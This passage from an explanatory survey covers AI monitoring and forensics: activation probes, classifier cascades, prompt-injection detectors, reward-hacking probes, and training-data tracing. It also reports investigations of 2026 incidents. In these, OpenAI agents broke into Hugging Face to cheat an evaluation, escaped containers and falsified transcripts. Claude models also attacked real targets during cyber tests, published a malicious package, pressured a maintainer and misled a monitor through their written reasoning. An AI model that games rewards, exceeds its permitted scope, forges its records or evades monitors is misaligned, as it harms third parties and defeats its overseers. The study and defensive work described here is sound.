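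| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

When the probe used the highest token score, it missed none of the attacks in long texts but flagged 44% of the harmless long texts. False alarms are more likely in longer texts because a single high-scoring token can trigger one. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Using the highest ten-token average instead reduced the false alarms to 1.2% and still caught 97% of the attacks, so Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for further tests.

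An attention probe trained directly on long texts missed only 1.3% of the attacks in them, but training it cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues also used an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code and kept the most successful versions. After about 2,500 designs, the search had produced max pooling, which had not been supplied as an example.

The last column of the table comes from a test that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each harmful request. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these requests. The probe that used the highest token score missed only 3.9%, but it raises too many false alarms on long texts to be usable. The final version of the test was milder than the word "adaptive" implies, because Gemini disguised each request only once, without feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues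 found that repeated attempts with feedback did not work significantly better, but a determined attacker might find a method that does. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Training a probe to wait for evidence

Cunningham and colleagues built their probe at Anthropic to detect exchanges in which Claude gives detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe has to score an answer as Claude writes it, so that the system can stop the answer partway through. But the training labels apply only to whole exchanges.

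This causes a problem when two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared beginning towards a 50% probability of harm, because half the examples that contain it have a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

where z̄ₜ is the average score of the latest 16 tokens and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. In an exchange with just two positions, scoring −3 and 3, the first would get 0.25% of the weight and the second 99.75%. The probe can then score the harmless beginning as harmless at almost no penalty. If it confidently flags something in a harmless exchange, the penalty is large.

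They tested the probe on about 7,000 attack attempts by people whose work had not gone into any classifier's training data. About 1.4% succeeded, almost as low a rate as for a classifier built from a complete language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse without the weighting or the averaging, or when it read fewer layers. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

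### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier classifier

In a cascade, a fast probe screens everything and passes the cases it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm by the probe then uses some extra computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the developer can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack.

In Anthropic's production design, the probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 then scores each of these, and the system combines the two scores:

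final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, so a system with a threshold of 0 would let the exchange continue. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers.

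They compared four systems. The earliest checks questions and answers separately. The second uses one classifier that reads each answer together with its question. The third puts a smaller classifier in front of a classifier like the second system's. The fourth, the production design, replaces the smaller classifier with the probe. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

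| System | Computing cost (earliest system = 100) | Traffic flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

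The 40-fold reduction in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the second system, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the earliest system, the reduction is about 29-fold. The production design's flag rate of 0.05% was measured on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a system scores traffic without acting on it. Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.38% for its original system in 2025, but the version in the table flagged 0.073%, and the two middle systems flagged less than the production design.

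The flag rate counts both real attacks and false alarms, so the false positive rate can be at most about 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the system would flag about 500. If these included 90 of 100 real attacks, 18% of the flags would be correct, compared with 8% in the earlier example.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but weak evidence that it is harder to defeat than the cascade of two classifiers. Testers found five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on that cascade. At the same rate, they would expect 1.7 in the 198,000 attempts on the production system, and would have about an even chance of finding no more than one. Testers in the same programme had also found no attack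 on the two-classifier cascade that got fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The cascade built by Kramár and colleagues instead accepts requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high ones, and passes only the rest to a language model. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. Passing about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. However, the error bars for most of these settings overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

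The two sets of results are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's probes read only the user's input and looked for cyberattacks, which resemble the everyday work of programmers and security staff. Anthropic's system also read the model's answers and looked for help with weapons, which come up much less often in ordinary use.

### Rules that give a reason

A probe's score shows that an exchange is suspicious, and the scores of individual tokens show roughly where, but neither shows why. Detectors that use attributions have the same limitation. PASA starts from an explanation, but its output shows an analyst only that the attributions changed by an unusual amount.

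Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, designed a monitor that also gives a reason. They took the idea from Snort and YARA, tools that security teams use to write and share readable rules for detecting malicious network traffic and files. GAVEL's rules refer to "cognitive elements", which are things a language model may be doing or discussing at a given token, such as making a threat, building trust or handling payment details. There were 23 elements in the experiments. The rule for phishing is

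create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

To train the element detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, generate 300 short examples of each element. They then asked the model they wanted to monitor to think about the element while revising each example, and recorded its activations as it wrote. They trained a small neural network to recognise the elements from these activations. As the monitored model runs, the network marks the elements present at each token, and GAVEL checks the rules against all the elements that have appeared so far in the conversation. A company can change a rule without retraining anything, as long as the new version uses only existing elements.

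Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and several scams. The average AUC was 0.99, and the monitor added less than 1% to the running time. A classifier that used the same kind of activations but was trained on whole categories of misuse flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. Elements learned from English examples also worked on conversations in Spanish and Mandarin.

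These figures probably overstate GAVEL's performance, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations. On two collections of general conversations, the false positive rates were 0.8% and 8.8%.

Readable rules can help a developer find the cause of a false alarm. The rule for romance scams requires emotional engagement, an instruction or a mention of payment, and either building trust or pretending to be human. A support chatbot that comforts a lonely user, earns the user's trust and later suggests going to the park would satisfy the rule, because telling someone to go somewhere counts as an instruction. A reviewer can notice this fault in the rule before release, which nobody could do by reading a probe's weights, and can add a condition such as a mention of payment.

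When a rule fires, an analyst can see which elements satisfied it and which tokens contained them, and can compare both with the text. The explanation stops at the elements, because an opaque network decides whether a token counts as, for example, building trust. An element can therefore be as unreliable as a named concept in a bottleneck model. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave the study of attacks designed to avoid the elements to future work. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported that GAVEL's developers were presenting it at the Black Hat security conference, and described it as still a research project.

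### Detecting prompt injection from attention

A successful prompt injection diverts the model from the user's instruction to a hidden one. *Attention Tracker* (2024) detects this diversion in the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. A language model has many components called attention heads, each of which computes its own set of these weights. In some heads, attention moves away from the user's instruction when the input contains an injection.

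The method first finds those heads by running the model on ordinary sentences, then on the same sentences followed by a simple injected command. For each head it measures the attention on the user's instruction. It keeps a head if

mean(normal) − k · sd(normal) > mean(attack) + k · sd(attack)

where sd is the standard deviation and k sets how clearly the two cases must differ. With k = 2, a head that averages 0.6 on normal text and 0.3 on attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases, passes the test because 0.5 is greater than 0.4. If both standard deviations were 0.1, it would fail.

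*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes a version that uses 30 normal sentences and 30 injections. It selected 19 attention heads in a Qwen model and 12 in a Gemma model. The detector's score is one minus the average attention these heads give to the user's instruction, so if that average falls from 0.6 to 0.25, the score rises from 0.4 to 0.75.

*Attention Tracker* reported that the same heads work on other datasets without retraining. Its tests used single-turn datasets, in which the model answers one request. Good results on these are weak evidence that the method works for an agent, which may read many documents before it acts. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) is the first to evaluate the method in a realistic agent setting, and tests whether the heads and the alarm threshold carry over. It also proposes replacing the single threshold with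 a trained linear classifier. The classifier needs labelled examples, whereas much of the original method's appeal was that it needed no training data from the setting where it would be used.

The detector may also miss an injection that fails, because the model's attention may stay on the user's instruction when it ignores a hidden command. Another detector described in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* is a probe trained to tell clean prompts from injected ones, so it is meant to detect the presence of an injection, whether or not the model obeys it. A defender who wants to know which web pages contain hidden commands may prefer this kind of detector, because they need to find failed attempts too.

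Attention can also help an analyst find the hidden command, since the weights show which tokens drew the model away from the instruction, but not what the command was meant to achieve. Collecting the weights also takes extra work, because the optimised software that normally runs language models does not return the full table.

### Detecting a model that cheats

Monitoring can also reveal misbehaviour that no outside attacker caused. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by finding the answers to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) links this problem to security by citing a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

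Goodfire, an interpretability company, found a direction for its probe much as Anthropic did for sleeper agents. It took the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of simple code examples, one honest and one cheating. To check what the direction represented, the researchers searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use, and another was about a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. The model's training on code examples cannot explain why such passages share a signal, so the direction probably represents something broader than one coding trick.

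This evidence does not fully support the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating. As with any probe, the model may not use the signal that the probe detects, and the same direction also activates when a model reads about cheating without cheating itself. An alarm based on the probes can still be useful. According to Goodfire, they caught cases that another language model missed when it read the first model's written reasoning. A developer could use them to pause a training run, or to find and repair tasks that cannot be completed honestly.

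Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three sets of tasks, using a broad definition that included copying a remembered solution instead of working one out. If half of runs involved reward hacking, a probe that caught 90% of cases with a false positive rate of 5% would be right in about 95% of its alarms. If there were only 100 attacks in a million exchanges, the same probe would be right in about 0.2% of its alarms.

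## Analysing an incident after an attack or failure

After an alarm, or an attack that set off no alarm, investigators have to find out why the model did what it did, because a wrong diagnosis leaves the real cause in place. If the cause was an instruction hidden in a web page, for example, a company would delete the page. If it was a backdoor in the training data, the company would remove the poisoned examples and retrain the model. If it was a habit the model picked up in ordinary training, the company would change how it trains the next model.

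### Preserving the evidence

Suppose a company's assistant reads a web page while answering a question, then emails the customer list to a stranger. To reproduce the failure, investigators need the exact version of the model, its standing instructions, the user's request, the page as it was at the time, the results of every tool the model used, and the settings that control how randomly it picks each token. If the attacker has since removed the malicious text from the page, or the company has updated the model, a rerun may go well without showing what went wrong the first time. A later section covers the rules that require companies to keep some of these records.

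For agents that work for hours, the records also need to include any summaries the agent wrote of its own transcript. When the transcript gets too long, the agent usually replaces the older part with a summary and continues from that, a step called compaction. An investigator who restarted the agent from the full transcript would be giving it information it no longer had after compaction.

Some models keep learning after release, so the version that misbehaved may exist only in the memory of one device. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik et al., 2024) describes a tool, AiP, that recovers it. AiP starts from a memory image, a copy of the computer's main memory and its graphics processor's memory. It finds the Python objects that describe the model's layers, uses them to locate the lower-level data structures, and follows those to the weights. It then rebuilds the model on the investigator's own machine,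 where the investigator can run tests such as Neural Cleanse. In the evaluation, AiP recovered 30 models without error. However, investigators have to copy the memory before the device restarts, and they cannot tell from the weights alone which inputs changed them.

Logs may be false. In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that many of these agents wanted to falsify their own transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. In the most advanced method, an agent broke out of its container, the isolated environment for its commands, and replaced part of the system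 that executed them, so that the transcript recorded one command while the computer ran another.

METR found clear evidence of this spoofing in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to print "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR saw were small tests, but its automated search missed several that the investigators found in other ways. A more careful forgery would have been harder to spot. The agents could also edit log files inside their containers, but those edits could not change the main transcript. Investigators should therefore prefer records that the model cannot alter, and check them against records kept by someone else. For example, the transcripts and Hugging Face's account both date the agents' loss of access to 13 July.

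Investigators may not know how many incidents have occurred. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic first used an AI-assisted search to select about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in them, but the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

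### Finding the responsible part of the input

The assistant that sent out the customer list may have read hundreds of passages before doing so. Yanting Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, call the search for the responsible ones context traceback. Their method scores a set of passages S by how likely the model is to produce the recorded output O when it sees only those passages and the original instruction I:

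score(S) = log p(O | I, S)

Scoring every passage separately is slow, so TracLLM scores groups of passages and repeatedly splits the highest-scoring groups. With 1,024 passages, it might start with eight groups of 128, keep the four with the highest scores, and split each in half to get eight groups of 64. In the eighth round it scores single passages, for a total of 64 scores instead of 1,024.

An investigator can measure a passage's importance by showing it to the model alone or by removing it from the full context. Each measure can miss passages that matter, and an attacker can exploit this. For example, an attacker might plant the same instruction in two documents, where either copy is enough to give the harmful output a probability of 0.9. Removing one copy leaves the probability at 0.9, so both copies appear irrelevant, although each has an obvious effect when shown alone. If the attacker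 instead splits the instruction between two documents, neither half has any effect alone, but removing either one stops the attack. TracLLM therefore combines several measures and keeps the highest result for each passage.

TracLLM can take several minutes for a single response. *AttnTrace* (2025), from the same research group, is faster because it uses the model's attention weights. It averages only the largest weights in each passage, which avoids the dilution that makes mean probe scores miss attacks in long texts. It also repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages, because several similar passages can divide the model's attention among them. In one demonstration, it found instructions hidden in a scientific paper to manipulate AI reviewers.

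Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents from a database and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who can add to the database can plant false answers there. RAGForensics, published by Baolei Zhang and colleagues in 2025, fetches the documents for a question that got a wrong answer and uses a language model to identify any that look poisoned. It removes those, fetches replacements and repeats the check. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2026), by members of the same group, proposes RAGOrigin, which scores each document by how high it ranked in the search, how closely its meaning matches the question and how much it influences the answer. It then uses clustering to separate the suspicious documents from the rest.

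A high attribution score means that a passage made the output more likely. The correct source for a correct answer also scores high, so an investigator still has to read the passage and judge whether someone planted it. The best check on the score is to delete the passage and rerun the model several times. One rerun is not enough, because the model's random choices can change the output even without the deletion.

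### Tracing behaviour to the training data

If the responsible passage is a meaningless string, the model may contain a backdoor, and the investigators need to find the training examples that introduced it. The most direct test would be to remove each example in turn, retrain the model and see whether the attack still works, but this is infeasible with millions of examples.

Influence functions estimate the result without any retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. If the model learned from n examples, removing example z changes its loss on a test input x by approximately

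(1/n) · ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's parameters, and H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. The product H⁻¹∇L(z)/n estimates how the parameters would change if the model were trained without z, and ∇L(x) converts that change into a change in the loss on x. An investigator can use the input from the incident as x and the model's wrong prediction as its label. A large positive value means the loss on the wrong prediction would be higher without z, so z helped to cause that prediction.

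The estimate works best for single examples, but poisoning usually involves many. Suppose a detector scores files that contain a certain string by the share of such training files labelled malicious. Ten malicious files contain the string, and an attacker adds 90 more, falsely labelled benign, which lowers the score to 0.10. Under squared-error loss, the method estimates that removing one poisoned file would raise the score by 0.001, which is nearly exact. Adding up the estimates for all 90 predicts a score of 0.19, but the true score without them is 1. Each poisoned file appears to have little effect because the other 89 would still keep the score low if it were removed.

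Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in 2021 that influence estimates for deep networks are often inaccurate and depend on details such as a network's depth and training. Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a large language model, so Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation in 2023 to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share a theme with the output more than its wording. This makes them useful for studying how a model generalises but harder to use as proof that one document caused one answer.

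Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, test groups of examples instead. Their method starts from one successful attack and repeatedly discards training data that had nothing to do with it:

- Cluster: it groups the training examples by how each would change the model's parameters.
- Unlearn: it adjusts the model to forget one cluster, which is much cheaper than retraining.
- Test: it checks the attack again. If the model is still at least as inclined to give the wrong verdict, the cluster is innocent and the method discards it.
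- Repeat: it clusters what is left and continues until it can discard nothing more.

In the string example, forgetting the 90 poisoned files together would raise the score from 0.10 to 1, so their effect is easy to see. Shan and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of poisoning attack against image and malware classifiers. Precision, the share of the identified examples that were really poisoned, was above 98.4%, and recall, the share of the poisoned examples that the method found, was above 96.8%. At those rates, if the training data contained 1,000 poisoned files, the method would find 968 of them and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. The results held up against four countermeasures that they designed to defeat the method.

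The method needs the complete training data and assumes that poisoning caused the wrong verdict. After an evasion attack there is no poisoned cluster to find, and the data remaining at the end may be unrelated to the attack. Redundancy could also be a problem, since making the model forget one poisoned cluster might not stop the attack if another is sufficient by itself. The method can test a classifier's wrong verdict as one clear outcome, whereas a language model can misbehave over thousands of steps.

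### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

The most thoroughly investigated failures of 2026 involved no outside attacker. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test that required it to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It then used credentials leaked by a security company's scanner to enter that company's database.

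On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. Mythos 5 had regularly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that it had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suspected motivated reasoning and recklessness, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July explanation, acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's own statements. It had used four methods to look again:

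- Reading the reasoning: investigators compared each action with the explanation the model wrote before it. Models do not write down everything that affects their actions.
- Follow-up questions: they cut the transcript off at a chosen point and asked the model about its situation. The answers depended on the wording of the question.
- Resampling: they edited the transcript, ran the model again from that point and measured whether its actions changed. Another model had to simulate the results of longer reruns, and misbehaviour earlier in the transcript may have encouraged more of it.
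- Reading activations: they looked for differences between the model's internal state and its words, using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, and a tool called the template lens.

### What Mythos 5 did with the evidence

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model's reasoning clearly treated such a result as real in about 1% of actions, described it as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in 27%. Part of this gap is expected, because the copies had to answer a direct question and had not read a prompt that denied any internet access. But the prompt does not easily explain why the model's answers changed over time. Shortly after committing to the PyPI plan, the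 model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, about 1,150 actions later.

The model also gave inconsistent answers. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the investigators promised that no operator would read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it took the acknowledgement back in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

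Resampling provided the strongest evidence against the July explanation, which was that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated. If that were right, evidence that the targets were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic added such evidence, including genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45%.

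When a single line explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, the model did not upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Reminders about scope worked only briefly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions outweigh an instruction it has already read.

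### The evidence from activations

The template lens, or T-lens, measures how strongly an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text. If an activation resembles those that usually precede "perhaps", it may encode doubt even when the model writes something confident. In sentences that described the environment as simulated but contained no words of uncertainty, the T-lens detected such words at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text.

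Results from the natural language autoencoders hinted at something similar. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had activations that the autoencoder described as showing something real. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder's description mentioned a real one. Anthropic excluded cases where nearby text raised the question of whether the environment was real. However, it gives no control figure like the one for the T-lens, so it is hard to say how unusual 19% is compared with how often the autoencoder calls things real elsewhere. The autoencoder can also confabulate, and may have called the payment page real because it looked real.

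Anthropic also applied the autoencoders to 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It found signs of rationalisation in 103 of them (4%), counting an answer only if at least ten tokens showed the signs in three or more of five repeated readings. One description was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may just summarise the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

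A check on another model does not rule out this reading. The third incident involved an internal research model that often wrote that it would not attack real targets and then carried on. The autoencoder reliably detected rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers of this kind, and in none of the answers in which the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. But the answers in which it stopped contain no argument for continuing, so a tool that only summarised the text would give the same result.

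Anthropic considers the activation evidence inconclusive by itself and says it only weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The case for biased reasoning would be almost as strong without this evidence. The activations might have helped show whether Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest, but Anthropic found no sign that it was explicitly aware.

### Different causes behind similar attacks

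Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model stated in its reasoning that the site was real, so a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation could not explain the attack. Anthropic edited the transcript in three ways to find out what would have stopped the model.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Wrote data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any contact with the target |
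|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Registration record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Notice on the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signs that Opus 4.7 lacked permission had a large effect, whereas more proof that the company was real had almost none. The model had treated anything it could reach from the test network as a permitted target. A developer trying to prevent a repeat would therefore have more success stating which targets are permitted than changing how real the environment looks.

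Read alone, the internal research model's transcript suggests more caution than the model usually showed. Near the end, the model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. However, when Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target.

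Written reasoning misled Anthropic's automated monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, much as it had misled the July account. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The effect was reversed with the internal research model, whose incident the monitor flagged only because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. The monitor found nothing in the actions alone.

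Anthropic did not find a definitive cause in training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes but did not become more common as training went on, so the training was probably not rewarding them consistently. The best evidence came from comparing two versions of the model that shared the first part of their training. One was then trained on a wider range of tasks that rewarded respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the model had to accept failure. In later tests, that version averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. The comparison follows the same logic as influence functions,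 but uses actual retraining instead of an estimate.

### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

Mythos 5 was also involved in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. In August, UK AISI said it could not yet be certain how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, a more cautious position than Anthropic had taken in July.

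In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) based their experiments on compaction, having the model summarise its work just before it submitted the malicious code. They then added to the summary up to 16 statements that indicated or stated outright that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue its task with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test. This let them compare the model's answers with its actions, given the same information.

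After about four additions, Mythos 5's answers usually described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person. With all 16 additions, the model still attacked in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. They found a gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they tested, including two from OpenAI. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all made by Anthropic.

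AISI's results strengthen Anthropic's conclusion that evidence of realism did little to restrain Mythos 5. However, a single plain statement was enough to block the original route in Anthropic's experiment, while plain statements in the summary had no visible effect in AISI's. The position of the statements may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, while AISI put its additions in a summary that the model read before up to 50 more turns of work. Anthropic's experiment with the scope reminder suggests that a gap of even a few turns matters.

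AISI's investigators also read the models' full reasoning and listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than any other model in the comparison. Every invalid argument the investigators found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite view.

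Both organisations had to use simulated tools in their reruns, so a model that claimed during a rerun to be in a simulation was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not show the gap, and they attribute this good result partly to its awareness that it might be in an alignment test.

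### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, as well as transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits on the analysis.

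The inquiry's main conclusion about motive, drawn from this material, was that the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and had already worked out the secret codes they were supposed to capture. Messages about the plan, the agents' private reasoning and the order of events all support this account, which makes it more reliable than one model's explanation of itself. The agents also seem to have made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even while trying to falsify the record of their actions.

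There was so much material that the counts are less certain than the general story. METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. According to one classifier, at least 20% of the agents under investigation were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. The investigators also thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI carried out its own reconstruction, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings.

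In all three investigations, the main conclusions came from records of what the models wrote and did. Anthropic and AISI also ran experiments that changed the information the model was given, and these provided the strongest evidence about causes. Only Anthropic's September assessment relied at all on activations. Anthropic trusts reading the records and asking follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience with these methods. But the July account came from reading alone, and only the resampling experiments showed how little the model's stated belief affected its actions.

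METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents at Anthropic. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission to question employees about confidential matters. AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR too, and Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI incident so that other researchers can test its interpretation.

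## What explanations reveal to attackers

Anyone who receives an explanation, including an attacker, learns something about the model. Suppose a company checks Android apps with the first toy detector, which adds up the weights of four features. If the company returns only a verdict, a malware author learns very little from each app submitted. If it also returns the gradient of the score as an explanation, the author gets all four weights at once, including the −3 for the maps library, which makes evasion easy.

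A model's weights come from its training data, so an explanation can also carry information about the records in that data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. They measure the leak by what the attacker gains from the explanation:

gain = success with outputs and explanations − success with outputs alone

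with everything else held constant. Many studies change the attack method at the same time, so their success rates can overstate how much the explanations contributed.

### Copying a model

An attacker with a copy of a detector can test altered files without the defender noticing. For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the gradient with respect to the input is w, so one gradient explanation is enough to copy the model.

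*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradients also reveal much of a neural network. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has about 78,500 weights. An ordinary answer gives the attacker one number and a gradient gives 784, so about 100 gradients could carry as much information as 78,500 ordinary answers. The paper proved that an attacker can come close to this limit for a simple two-layer network. The number of queries needed grows roughly as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on the number of inputs.

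Researchers trained copies of image classifiers, some to match only the original's outputs and others to match its gradients as well. Copying a single-layer network that read handwritten digits took one query with gradients, compared with about 1,000 without. A convolutional network took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without on the same digits, and 100 and 10,000 on small photographs. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. The saving was large even when the queries were random noise. Ten queries with gradients produced a copy that read 84% of the digits correctly, while 10,000 without gradients produced one that read 71%.

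Copying a large network can still take millions of queries. In a later attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, gradients cut the number of queries from 20 million to 2.5 million for a copy with 81% accuracy on photographs.

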